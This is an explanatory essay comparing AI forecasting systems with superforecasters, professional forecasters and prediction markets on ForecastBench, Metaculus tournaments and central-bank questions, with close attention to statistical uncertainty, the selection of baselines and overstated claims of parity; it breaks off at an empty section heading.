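Besides the market price, ForecastBench has a second strong baseline, the superforecaster median, which is the middle forecast among the superforecasters who answered a question. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched it. How much this result means depends on how hard the median is to beat and how well anyone can compare forecasts made two years apart.

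### Why a selected crowd is hard to beat

Averaging forecasts removes error even when nobody in the group is especially skilled. Suppose n people give probabilities p₁ to pₙ for one question with outcome o, and their average is m. Then

average of (pᵢ − o)² = (m − o)² + average of (pᵢ − m)²

The left side is the members' average Brier score, and the first term on the right is the score of their average forecast. The last term is the spread of the forecasts, which is never negative, so the average forecast cannot score worse than the members do on average. If three people say 60%, 70% and 95% and the event happens, their Brier scores average 0.084, while their average forecast of 75% scores 0.063.

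Selecting accurate people lowers the left side before any averaging. It works only if their accuracy lasts, because people who were just lucky will fall back toward the average in the next round. The Good Judgment Project, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting team, tested this in the tournament it won. It put the top 2% of its first-year forecasters, 60 people, in five elite teams for the second year. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found no sign that these superforecasters fell back toward the average.

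| Second-year group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Ordinary teams, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

These are average Brier scores of individual members, halved from Brier's original 0-to-2 scale. Members chose which questions to answer, which can distort raw averages, but the superforecasters still led by a wide margin after Mellers and colleagues standardized the scores within each question. They also made more forecasts per question, averaging 7.8 against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

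### The margins that IARPA set

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency behind the tournament, used the unweighted average of a group of forecasters as its baseline, not a 50% forecast. According to the US government's case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, five research teams sent in forecasts every day, and an independent evaluator compared them with that average. The average already benefited from the spread term above.

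IARPA wanted teams to beat the control group's average by 20% in the first year and 50% in the fourth, according to *Superforecasting Notes*, a reader's summary of Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book on the project. The Good Judgment Project beat it by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, according to a passage of the book quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The government's case study puts the margin after two years at about 70%. IARPA then stopped working with the other teams. If the control group had a Brier score of 0.20, the fourth-year target would have been 0.10, and the project's first-year score would have been 0.08.

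Tetlock and colleagues attribute about 10% of the improvement to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, 10% to training, 10% to teams and prediction markets, and 35% to the statistical method for combining forecasts. This method gave more weight to people with good records and then moved the result toward 0% or 100%, which is called extremizing. Extremizing can help because people often hold different pieces of evidence. If two forecasters start from 50% and each has independent evidence that justifies 70%, their average is 70%, but someone with both pieces of evidence should say about 84%.

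Extremizing remains controversial. AI Impacts cites an expert who thought extremizing's success in the tournament was a fluke. It also notes that the combining algorithm did little for superforecasters, who were already good.

The book also reports that teams of ordinary forecasters were about 10% better than the crowd's combined forecast, prediction markets were about 20% better than those teams, and superforecaster teams were 15% to 30% better than the markets. If these percentages are reductions in error, superforecaster teams had 39% to 50% less error than the crowd. A developer whose system beat any one of these benchmarks could claim that it beat "human forecasters".

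ForecastBench's superforecaster median is somewhere below the strongest human baseline. It combines forecasts from selected people, but they did not work in teams, and a plain median gives no extra weight to the best of them.

### From October 2025 to July 2026

In October 2025, superforecasters still led. Bastani and colleagues reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for the superforecaster median and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best language model. Measured against always forecasting 50%, the superforecasters' skill is 68% and GPT-4.5's is 60%. Measured against the superforecasters, GPT-4.5's skill is −25%. Bastani and colleagues projected that language models would catch up around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

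By October 2025, the public's median forecast had already fallen to 22nd, from second a year earlier, when it trailed only the superforecasters. The drop shows that many entries had overtaken the public, but not by how much. The two ranks also come from different scoring methods, because the Institute had switched from plain Brier scores to difficulty-adjusted ones.

The July 2026 announcement concerned the overall score, which combines market and data questions. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether each leading system differed from the superforecaster median. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All four are above 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the Institute described the systems as statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On market questions alone,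 Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, which the Institute said was a first for any model.

### What a p-value of 0.41 can show

The p-value is how often luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. A large p-value means that the data are compatible with equal accuracy, but they may also be compatible with a substantial difference, especially when there are few questions.

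Half of the superforecasters' overall score comes from only 57 resolved market questions. The other half comes from 521 outcomes on data questions, so each market outcome counts about nine times as much. In August, Cassi's market score was 0.0047 better than the superforecasters'. Dominus, the forum author who analyzed the market scores, published 95% intervals that extend about 0.017 either side of each score, so the margin of error on the difference is about 0.024. Cassi could be anywhere from 0.029 better than the superforecasters to 0.020 worse. A system 0.020 worse would have a Brier Index of about 72 on market questions, roughly the score of the due-date price.

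More AI forecasts cannot fix this, because the superforecasters' score would be uncertain by 0.017 even if Cassi's were known exactly. The superforecasters' round had 90 market questions, and if all of them resolve, the uncertainty in their score will shrink only to about 0.013.

To demonstrate parity, the Institute could use an equivalence test, deciding in advance how large a difference matters and then showing that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. The test is weak if the limit is too wide. The 2024 study of twelve models used a limit of 0.081, which was wide enough to include forecasting 50% on every question. Bastani and colleagues called the gap of 0.02 between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters modest. If that were the limit, Cassi's market score would fail the test.

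The Institute's caveats are consistent with this. It wrote that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, that scores may shift as more questions resolve, and that the results fit parity better than AI superiority. It also warned that its comparison with forecasts from 2024 grows less reliable over time.

Repeated attempts are another problem, which some superforecasters raised in a survey that the Institute published in February 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one who expected that, with enough evaluations, an AI system would eventually pass the human mark by chance. Suppose 20 systems are all slightly less accurate than the superforecasters, and luck puts any one of them ahead 16% of the time. If their luck is independent, the chance that at least one gets ahead is 97%. Real entries answer many of the same questions, so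 their luck isn't independent and the effect is smaller, but the top scores on a long leaderboard will still be partly due to luck. The Good Judgment Project dealt with this by testing its best forecasters again on the following year's questions.

### Seventeen entries ahead on data questions

The Institute also reported that 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on its preliminary leaderboard, which covers only data questions. Until shortly before, only one entry, from Google DeepMind, had done so. Three entries from the company Torchcast held the top places.

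An entry joins this leaderboard once 225 of its data forecasts have resolved, typically about ten days after submission, when only its seven-day forecasts can have resolved. The Institute says its analysis shows that these early rankings are robust. However, Good Judgment points out that four DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026 and only one of them still did in mid-April.

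Still, luck is a less likely explanation for seventeen entries than for one, even if some are versions of the same system. The result is plausible, because a forecaster can do well on a data question by looking up a series and counting how often it rose, which software does easily and people find tedious. The Institute itself says that language models may have an advantage on such questions. A rule that counts past temperatures beat a leading AI entry on French weather questions, so a superforecaster working by hand is not the strongest baseline for those questions. Good Judgment says nobody would hire superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a city.

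### Comparing 2024 with 2026

No AI system in the July comparison answered the same questions as the superforecasters at the same time. The superforecasters forecast only once, in July 2024. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged that even GPT-4.5, released seven months later, had no questions in common with the superforecasters, so comparing the two relied entirely on other models' results.

On data questions, a chain of models that took part in several rounds links the superforecasters to newer models. Suppose the superforecasters scored 0.03 better than an old model in 2024, and a new model scored 0.03 better than the same old model in 2026. The statistical adjustment would rate the superforecasters and the new model as equal. But if the old model's accuracy had worsened by 0.01 because its knowledge was out of date, the new model would really be 0.01 behind the superforecasters. According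 to Dominus, the Institute limits this bias by excluding models from the difficulty estimates once more than a year has passed since their training ended.

On market questions, the market price is the common reference for comparing Cassi with the superforecasters. The superforecasters beat the 2024 price by 0.0173, and Cassi beat later prices by 0.0220. This comparison is fair only if the prices were about equally hard to beat in both periods.

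### An index that fell without new forecasts

The superforecasters' published index on market questions fell by 4.7 points between April and August 2026, although their forecasts had not changed. Dominus's figures show how a rise in average difficulty caused the fall.

| | 9 April 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Superforecasters' gap to the due-date price | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
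| Adjusted Brier score (sum of the two) | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Superforecasters' Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Due-date price's Brier Index | 76.3 | 72.3 |

Only one of the questions that resolved in those months came from the superforecasters' own round. Their index lead over the due-date price also shrank, from 4.0 points to 3.3, because the same gap in Brier scores changes the index less when scores are worse.

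Percentage comparisons also change with average difficulty. In April, Good Judgment calculated that the best AI entry's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters' (0.059 against 0.039). With the same forecasts and August's average difficulty, it would have been about 33% larger.

This drift did not put Cassi ahead, because the software adds the same number to everyone's score, but it made AI's improvement look smaller than it was. The best AI entry's index rose only from 75.8 in April to 76.6 in August. An entry with the same gap to the market as April's best would have scored about 71.8 in August, so the real improvement was closer to five points than one.

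### Good Judgment's objections

In July 2026, the company Good Judgment replied to the Institute that the AI systems had been compared with a fixed set of superforecasters' forecasts from 2024. It said the superforecasters had worked largely alone, updated their forecasts very little, and answered questions unlike those its clients ask. Good Judgment grew out of Tetlock's tournament team and sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in their reputation. Tetlock is also a co-author of the ForecastBench paper, so the dispute is partly between former colleagues.

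The number of forecasters matters least. Good Judgment says about eight superforecasters answered each ForecastBench question, while even its most basic commercial jobs use 16 or more. If individual forecasts typically differ from the group's average by ten percentage points, averaging n people's forecasts gives an expected Brier score 0.01/n higher than averaging a very large group's. Going from eight people to 16 would improve the score by only about 0.0006.

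Teamwork could matter more. In Tetlock's tournament, teams were 23% more accurate than individuals but only about 10% more accurate than the wisdom of the crowd, because averaging separate forecasts already removes much individual error. If teamwork had removed 10% of the superforecasters' error on ForecastBench's market questions, their August index would have been about 77.3, slightly above Cassi's 76.6, a difference well within the margin of error. This estimate is rough because the 10% comes from ordinary forecasters.

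The objection about updating is stronger as an argument about practical value than as a complaint about fairness, because an AI entry also gives only one set of forecasts per round. Superforecasters' average Brier score in the tournament fell from 0.13 in a question's first week to 0.04 in its last, and a client who pays for forecasts gets the later ones too. AI systems can also update at little cost, so a contest with daily revisions would not necessarily favor people.

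Good Judgment is right about the age of the human forecasts, as the Institute's own caveats show. The Institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had published no results from it by early December. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July announcement for its claim that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top human performance on traditional questions, a stronger claim than the Institute made. A new round would let people and current systems answer the same questions on the same day. Good Judgment has said that a round designed like the last one would only make the human forecasts more recent.

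### One system or many

A reader called aog, commenting on the October 2025 post by Bastani and colleagues, objected instead that the comparison put the model at a disadvantage. The Institute had compared a single language model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than its individual members. The reader suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people.

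This objection is weaker against the July result. Cassi's system combines forecasts from several models, and xAI had averaged eight forecasts for the entry that Murphy tested. But eight runs of one model vary less than eight people's forecasts would, because the runs share the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. Averaging them therefore removes little error.

Combining different models can help more. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested this in September 2026 with ForecastBench forecasts from 70 models. They sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 shared outcomes, and found the most accurate model in each group. They then combined pairs of weaker models, using the formula

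combined forecast = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂, capped at 100%

The weights were chosen to minimize the Brier score on half of the outcomes and tested on the other half. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the best single model, and in all 16 at least one pair came within 5% of its score. Adding a third model raised the count from 11 groups to 12, but with four or five models it was 11 again.

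These counts depend on picking the right pair after seeing the results. Each group had about 70 weaker pairs on average, and the best of 70 will often be lucky. Of all 1,121 pairs, 28% matched or beat the best model, but only 6% did with a simple average. Hindsight also helps the best single model, since Peng and colleagues identified it from the same test scores. Their random split is another weakness because it puts outcomes from the same period in both halves, while a forecaster choosing weights in advance could learn only from earlier outcomes.

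The weights need not add up to 1, so they may also help by lowering every forecast when models predict "yes" too often. Peng and colleagues found that correcting single models in this way did not generally explain the gains. The gains were especially common on finance questions, where the best single models scored between 0.210 and 0.247, only slightly better than always forecasting 50%.

Peng and colleagues did not compare their pairs with the superforecasters. A fair contest would choose both sides as Tetlock's project chose its elite teams, picking the most accurate models and people on one set of questions and combining each side's forecasts on the next. Selection also matters for AI systems. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that in a live tournament that summer, a team of the ten best bots came close to a team of professional forecasters, while a team of all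 274 bots did far worse.

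## The Metaculus tournaments: professionals and a one-prompt bot

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a contest in which AI systems and skilled people answer the same new questions at the same time. This avoids the main weakness of ForecastBench, which compares current AI systems with superforecasters' answers from 2024. The contest, now called FutureEval, began in the third quarter of 2024 and takes place three times a year. Its two baselines are a team of ten professional forecasters and a simple bot that gives a language model a single prompt and a summary of the news.

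### How a season works

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the season that ran from January to April 2026. Metaculus asked 327 questions and later annulled 30, leaving 297. Just over half were yes/no questions, 31% asked for a number (such as Tesla's worldwide deliveries in the first quarter), and the rest were multiple choice. A new question opened every two hours and closed 90 minutes later. In all, 173 bots took part.

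The ten professionals, whom Metaculus picks for their record on the site and their clear explanations, answered a random sample of these questions, 99 of which counted. They had three days per question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast in the last 90 minutes of those three days and could not see the professionals' answers. Nobody knew the outcomes yet, so leakage was impossible.

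Metaculus then compares a team of bots with a team of professionals. The bot team consists of the ten bots with the highest total scores on the questions that the professionals did not answer. Each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities for a yes/no question and the average of their probability distributions for a numerical question.

Metaculus chooses the bots on separate questions, so a bot can't get into the team by being lucky on the questions that decide the result. The bots still have a small advantage, because Metaculus picks them after the season, from questions about the same few months, but picks the professionals beforehand. However, the professionals use language models too, according to Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), so a bot that matches them has matched people with AI assistance.

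### Peer scores and head-to-head scores

Both of the contest's scores build on the log score. The peer score compares the probability that an entrant gave to the actual outcome with the ones the other entrants gave:

Peer score = 100 × [ln(own probability) − average of ln(each other entrant's probability)]

Suppose three bots give an event probabilities of 80%, 60% and 30%, and it happens. The natural logarithms are −0.223, −0.511 and −1.204. The first bot scores 100 × [−0.223 − (−0.511 − 1.204)/2], which is 63. The second scores 20 and the third −84. Before rounding, peer scores always add up to zero, so the average score is zero and higher is better. FutureEval uses the spot peer score, a version that counts only the forecast that stands when the question closes.

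An entrant can't change what the others forecast, so the subtracted term doesn't affect the best strategy. Honest probabilities maximize the expected peer score, just as they do the expected log score.

The head-to-head score compares only two forecasters or teams. For the bot team against the professionals it is

Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professionals' probability)

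where both probabilities are again those given to the actual outcome. The median of the three bots above is 60%. If the professionals' median is 75% and the event happens, the bot team scores 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), or −22. If it does not happen, the two sides gave "no" 40% and 25%, and the bot team scores +47.

Neither score measures skill against a simple rule. A bot with an average peer score of 15 is well ahead of the other bots, but its score would change if weaker or stronger bots entered. Metaculus reports that 67% of the season's yes/no questions resolved "no". On such a set, always forecasting 33% would beat always forecasting 50% by about 6 points a question. Metaculus could easily add that rule as an entrant, which would show readers how far the average bot is ahead of a base rate.

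### Six seasons against the professionals

The last column of the table converts each average into the typical ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it.

| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% interval | Bots' probability as a share of the professionals' |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 89% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 91% |
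| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 84% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | 99.7% |

The series has no comparison with professionals for autumn 2025. The intervals for the first four scores overlap so much that the true figure could have been about −15 throughout, despite the apparent decline. The jump from −20 to −1.25 is about four times its standard error, too large to be luck.

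The interval also narrowed by more than half between spring 2025 and spring 2026, although the number of questions hardly changed (93 and 99). It narrowed because scores on individual questions varied less around their average, by about 18 points instead of about 42. The bots' forecasts had moved much closer to the professionals' on individual questions as well as on average.

The bots' gains differed by question type. In spring 2026 the bot team was 2.5 points behind on yes/no questions and 3.5 points ahead on numerical ones, after trailing by 23 points on numerical questions a year earlier. Metaculus warns against reading much into the numerical result, since there were only 27 such questions. Bots also have some advantages on numerical questions that are unrelated to forecasting skill. If a question asks for a count, such as aircraft deliveries, a bot can put all its probability on whole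 numbers, which a person drawing a curve on a screen can't easily do. Metaculus converts such questions to a different format when it notices them. Its system also rejects forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's stated range, so the bots aren't scored on their very worst numerical answers.

### What 99 questions can establish

The p-value for summer 2026 was 0.935, which is consistent with equal accuracy but does not prove it. The data would look much the same if either the professionals or the bots were really 3 points better.

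The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but it is weaker evidence that the bots and professionals performed equally well. A gap of 0.26 with a p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about 6 points, compared with 3.6 in spring. Wilson also found no significant change between the two seasons (p = 0.784), so there is no good reason to say that the bots gained on the professionals over the summer.

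How many questions would it take to detect a real gap? If single-question scores vary by 18 points, and the tester wants an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the number is

n = 7.84 × (18 ÷ gap)²

where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², the first number being for the 5% level and the second for the 80% chance. A true gap of 5 points needs about 100 questions, which is what a season provides. A true gap of 1.25 points needs about 1,600, or more than five years of seasons like that one. A gap of 0.26 points would need nearly 38,000.

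A gap of 0.26 points is too small to matter, though, so an equivalence test is more useful. The spring result passes one with a limit of 5 points, since its interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37. Five points is the difference between forecasting 71% and 75% for an event that happens. The summer result narrowly fails the same test. Showing that the teams are equal to within 2 points would take about 850 questions, even if they were truly equal.

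The two teams' average scores were close in spring 2026, even though the professionals did better on 64% of the questions. The professionals would rarely win that many if each side had an even chance on every question, but a forecaster can win more often without having a better average. Suppose an event has a 95% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 97% beats one who says 95% by about 2 points if it happens and loses by 51 points if it does not. Over many such questions, the first forecaster would win about 95% of the time and still have a worse average. The bots' wins in spring were fewer but often larger, as would happen if the professionals were sometimes a little too confident.

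The professionals also look better when compared individually. Metaculus ranked all the individuals on the 99 shared questions, and nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot. In summer, four professionals did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. So taking the median appears to help bots more than professionals, possibly because the professionals read one another's forecasts, which leaves less independent error for a median to remove.

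### A bot with one prompt

Most developers can't afford to hire ten professional forecasters, but anyone can copy the other baseline. Metaculus enters dozens of its own bots, 65 of them in spring 2026, which share a prompt of about 30 lines and differ mainly in their language model. A news service supplies each bot with a summary of recent articles. Under the prompt, which Metaculus publishes in full, the model has to note how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, and one way each answer could come about before it gives a probability. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. Each bot does this five times and combines the answers.

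The prompt has stayed nearly the same since 2024, so the bot is a fairly steady yardstick for everything that developers add around a model, which they call the scaffold. For a long time the scaffolds added surprisingly little. These are the best ranks that a one-prompt bot achieved:

| Season | Rank among all bots |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 4th (GPT-4o) |
| October–December 2024 | 6th (o1-preview) |
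| January–March 2025 | 1st (o1) |
| April–June 2025 | 2nd of 96 (o3) |
| Autumn 2025 | 14th of 134 |
| Spring 2026 | 18th of 173 (GPT-5.1) |

In Metaculus's own analysis of autumn 2025, one of its bots came 10th, but Metaculus had modified that bot with agentic search, in which the model chooses what to look up next. Its best bot without that change came 14th. This is the right figure for the one-prompt baseline, which therefore dropped out of the top ten. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of Metaculus's bots was in the top ten.

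### What a scaffold adds

The table partly reflects scaffolds slowly becoming useful, but a bot's rank also depends on which language model it uses and which ones its rivals use.

The one-prompt bot probably won in early 2025 because of its model. Wilson and Bash concluded from that season that the choice of model mattered most and that prompting and infrastructure added only marginal gains. They also mentioned that most competitors had avoided o1 because it was expensive. Bots with scaffolds on weaker models lost to o1 without one, which leaves open how o1 would have done with a scaffold. The original GPT-4o bot also shows how much the model matters. Metaculus kept entering it, and over three seasons it fell from 4th to 17th to 44th, second to last.

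By spring 2026 the advantage had probably reversed. Metaculus does not change its bots during a season, but other developers may switch to a newer model at any time. Nine of the ten highest-scoring outside developers who answered Metaculus's survey used GPT-5.4, while the best one-prompt bot used GPT-5.1. Its fall to 18th place is partly due to this older model, so the rank alone exaggerates how much the winners' scaffolds helped.

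A fair test of a scaffold holds the model constant. In autumn 2025 the top five scaffolded bots beat a one-prompt bot running the same model, GPT-5, by 5 to 11 peer-score points a question. Metaculus estimates that one-prompt bots gain about 0.9 points a month as new models come out. At that rate the lead is equivalent to six to twelve months of progress, and Metaculus puts the benefit of a good scaffold at around nine months. Alexander, writing in November 2026, put plain models about six months behind the specialized systems.

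These figures describe the best scaffolds, which Metaculus identified after seeing the scores, so luck has inflated them somewhat. Typical scaffolds did much worse. In spring 2026, only 17 of the 111 bots from outside developers finished above the best one-prompt bot. Some of the others ran weaker models or lost points by missing questions, since the ranking adds up scores. Even so, five out of six outside developers would have placed higher by copying Metaculus's public code and choosing the right model.

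The best of 65 one-prompt bots was chosen with hindsight, so it looks like a stronger baseline than one a developer could have named in January. In a separate ranking of Metaculus's own bots, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points with its reasoning effort set to high and 4.6 at its standard setting. The difference of nearly 7 points is about as much as a good scaffold adds. The high setting won in all eight pairs that Metaculus tested. If the pairs were independent, this would happen by chance once in 256 tries, but they were not quite independent because they all answered the same questions. A claim to have beaten "a one-prompt bot" therefore needs to name the model and its settings.

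The choice of news service mattered much less. Eleven bots ran the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different sources of information, and Metaculus attributed the differences among the leading services to noise. The best two averaged 3.5 and 3.2 points, each with a margin of error of several points.

Among the autumn 2025 prize winners who answered the survey, 86% combined several forecasts, and those who capped their probabilities short of 0% and 100% tended to score better. Winners typically called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 for the others. Of the top 15 winners, 40% said they calculated base rates explicitly and rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower-placed half. These are correlations from 39 respondents, with many features tested at once. When Metaculus corrected for multiple testing in the spring 2026 survey, none of the 33 features was significant.

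One-prompt bots could soon match the professionals. In May 2026, Metaculus projected from a linear trend that they would do so around June 2027. Alexander expects plain models to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026.

### Larger teams did worse

In spring 2026 Metaculus tested how the number of bots in a team affects the accuracy of their median forecast. It ranked the bots by their performance on questions the professionals did not answer, then added them to the team in that order. The top bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals. Teams of two to ten all scored around −2, and a team of four had the best score, though the differences among these teams were within the noise. Beyond ten bots the scores got worse, and they levelled off at about fifty.

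The pattern was the same in summer 2026. Wilson reports that the ten best bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.1. The larger team's score was about the same as that of the ten best bots in 2024. A developer could accurately describe the summer 2026 season as "AI matches professionals" or "AI trails professionals badly", depending on which of the two results they reported.

Adding weak bots to a team raises its members' average error. Averaging the forecasts removes little of that error if the new bots make the same mistakes as the old ones, which is likely when dozens of them share a prompt. A median also follows the majority. If ten good bots forecast 90% and forty weaker ones forecast 60%, the median is 60%, and if the event happens, the large team scores 41 points worse than the ten good bots would have alone. The most accurate crowd in these tests was a small one whose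 members the organizer had chosen for their past performance, much like the Good Judgment Project's elite teams.

### The crowd and the Metaculus Cup

The public is a weaker baseline than the professionals. Janna Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, scored language models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models' Brier scores appeared better than the human crowd's but were significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters'.

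Bots can also compete directly with the public in the Metaculus Cup, the site's most popular tournament for people. Metaculus (2026) lets them enter but not win prizes. Its one-prompt bots have done well or badly there depending on whom one counts:

| Cup | Model | Rank among all entrants | Rank among those who answered over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
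| Autumn 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

In spring 2026 the bot placed in the top 3% of all entrants but in the lower half of the regulars. Everyone who beat it was a regular, probably because the Cup adds up points across questions, so occasional players have little chance of placing high. It would be accurate to call the bot "better than 97% of human forecasters", but most of those people had answered only some of the questions.

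Bots with good scaffolds placed much higher in 2026. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot from the company Preseen came third in the spring Cup. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, but compares the results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests. Alexander went further in November, citing the Cup and ForecastBench as evidence that AI has at least matched the best human forecasters.

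A bot could finish first in one Cup by luck, especially when many bots enter. All three bots in the summer Cup's top five on that date had already competed in spring. Laertes had been on the ten-bot team that played the professionals, and manticAI and cassi had finished fourth and sixth in the spring bot tournament. Bots that were merely lucky in spring would probably have fallen back by August.

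## The AIA Forecaster and the Fed test: does a model add to the market price?

Many questions about politics and the economy now have a prediction market price that anyone can look up for free. On those questions, an AI forecaster is useful only if its forecast contains information that the price lacks. A forecaster can do this even if it is less accurate than the price on average.

### How accurate the prices are

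Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues studied about a million resolved contracts and questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Avi Blizovsky (2026), on the Israeli science site Hayadan, gives the exact count as 1,014,122, from twelve subjects over a decade. Events with a forecast probability of p% happened about p% of the time, a property called calibration. The team first released the study as a preprint, *The knowability of the future*, and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026.

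A calibrated forecast can be easy to beat, although the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) wrote "Can't beat that" in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) gives the example of a sport in which every game has a winner and a loser. A market that gave every team a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated but uninformative, with a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who named each winner with certainty and was wrong in 1% of games would be slightly miscalibrated but score 0.01.

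Decker therefore compared Brier scores and found that the markets consistently beat every other kind of forecast in the comparison except sports betting odds, which are themselves market prices. But in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) found that simple rules forecast disease better than the markets did, and they note that traders typically lack expertise in epidemiology.

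Prices are also biased in particular subjects. Blizovsky reports that the million forecasts were too high for military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analyzed 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, the errors depended on the subject, the time left and the size of the trades, and the main pattern was underconfidence (prices too close to 50%). A simple rule that corrects a known bias can beat the price without using any news. If conflict contracts priced at 20% came true 15% of the time, subtracting five points from each would improve the Brier score by 0.05², or 0.0025.

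### Superforecasters and interest rates

Human forecasters have a record of beating markets on central bank decisions. Traders in interest-rate futures bet on future rates, so futures prices imply a probability for each possible decision by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Joel Suss of the Financial Times found that superforecasters were on average 30% more accurate than the futures in 2024–2025, according to Good Judgment's *Alternative data*. A later article by Suss, quoted in Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar*, reports that they also beat the futures in 2023. Good Judgment sells these forecasts and chose which findings to quote, but the newspaper did the calculations.

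*Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, by Good Judgment's own data scientist, Chris Karvetski, compares superforecasters with Polymarket on 25 meetings of four central banks. When scores were averaged within each meeting and then across meetings, the superforecasters scored 0.102 and Polymarket 0.126, making the superforecasters 19% better. When all 1,756 daily forecasts counted equally, they were 15% better. These forecasts are weaker evidence than 1,756 independent forecasts would be, because they cover only 25 decisions and central banks often move together.

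A forecasting record can also look better than it is when the questions are nearly settled. According to the news digest Briefly, a study found that the outcome Kalshi favored the day before each Fed meeting from 2022 onward was always right. By then, there is often little left to predict. Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi's traders put the chance of no change at 99% before the January 2026 meeting. Counting correct favorites also gives a 60% forecast the same credit as a 99% forecast.

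### How the AIA Forecaster works

AIA Labs, part of the investment firm Bridgewater, built an AI system for questions of this kind. *AIA Forecaster* describes how it produces a probability:

1. Ten agents research the question separately, each running OpenAI's o3 model. Each one chooses its next search after reading the results of the last, and then gives a probability with its reasoning.
2. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements among the ten, such as two different base rates, and searches for evidence that would settle them. If it has high confidence in a revised forecast, that forecast replaces the average of the ten. Otherwise the average stands.
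3. A formula moves the result away from 50% by multiplying its log odds by √3, or about 1.73. A forecast of 60% becomes 67%, and one of 80% becomes 92%.

Alur and colleagues added the last step because language models give probabilities too close to 50%. They took √3 from earlier research instead of fitting it to their own test data, which avoids one way of inflating the score.

On the 498 questions of ForecastBench's July 2024 round, a single agent scored 0.118, the average of ten agents scored 0.114, and the supervisor's version scored 0.1125. Moving the forecasts away from 50% improved the full system's score to 0.1076. The superforecasters' median scored 0.1110, so the system beat it only because of this last step. Unlike the developers of FiveThirtyNine, Alur and colleagues also adjusted the human forecasts, using the multiplier that gave those forecasts their best score, and the system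 still did better.

| Test | Forecasts | AIA Forecaster | Superforecasters | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, July 2024 round | 498 | 0.1076 | 0.1110 | – |
| ForecastBench, August 2025 snapshot | 602 | 0.1099 | 0.1152 | – |
| Market questions only | 76 | 0.0753 | 0.0740 | 0.0965 |
| MarketLiquid (backtest) | 1,610 | 0.1258 | – | 0.1106 |
| Live markets | 64 | 0.1002 | – | 0.1111 |

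None of the three differences from the superforecasters is statistically significant (p = 0.15, 0.09 and 0.43), which is consistent with parity but doesn't prove it. The comparison was also a backtest.

On the 76 market questions, the system had the market price in its prompt. Without the price in its prompt, it scored 0.085, still better than the market price but clearly worse than the superforecasters. Part of its lead over the price may come from newer information, because its searches ran up to the due date, when the price it was shown was ten days old.

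### A harder set of markets

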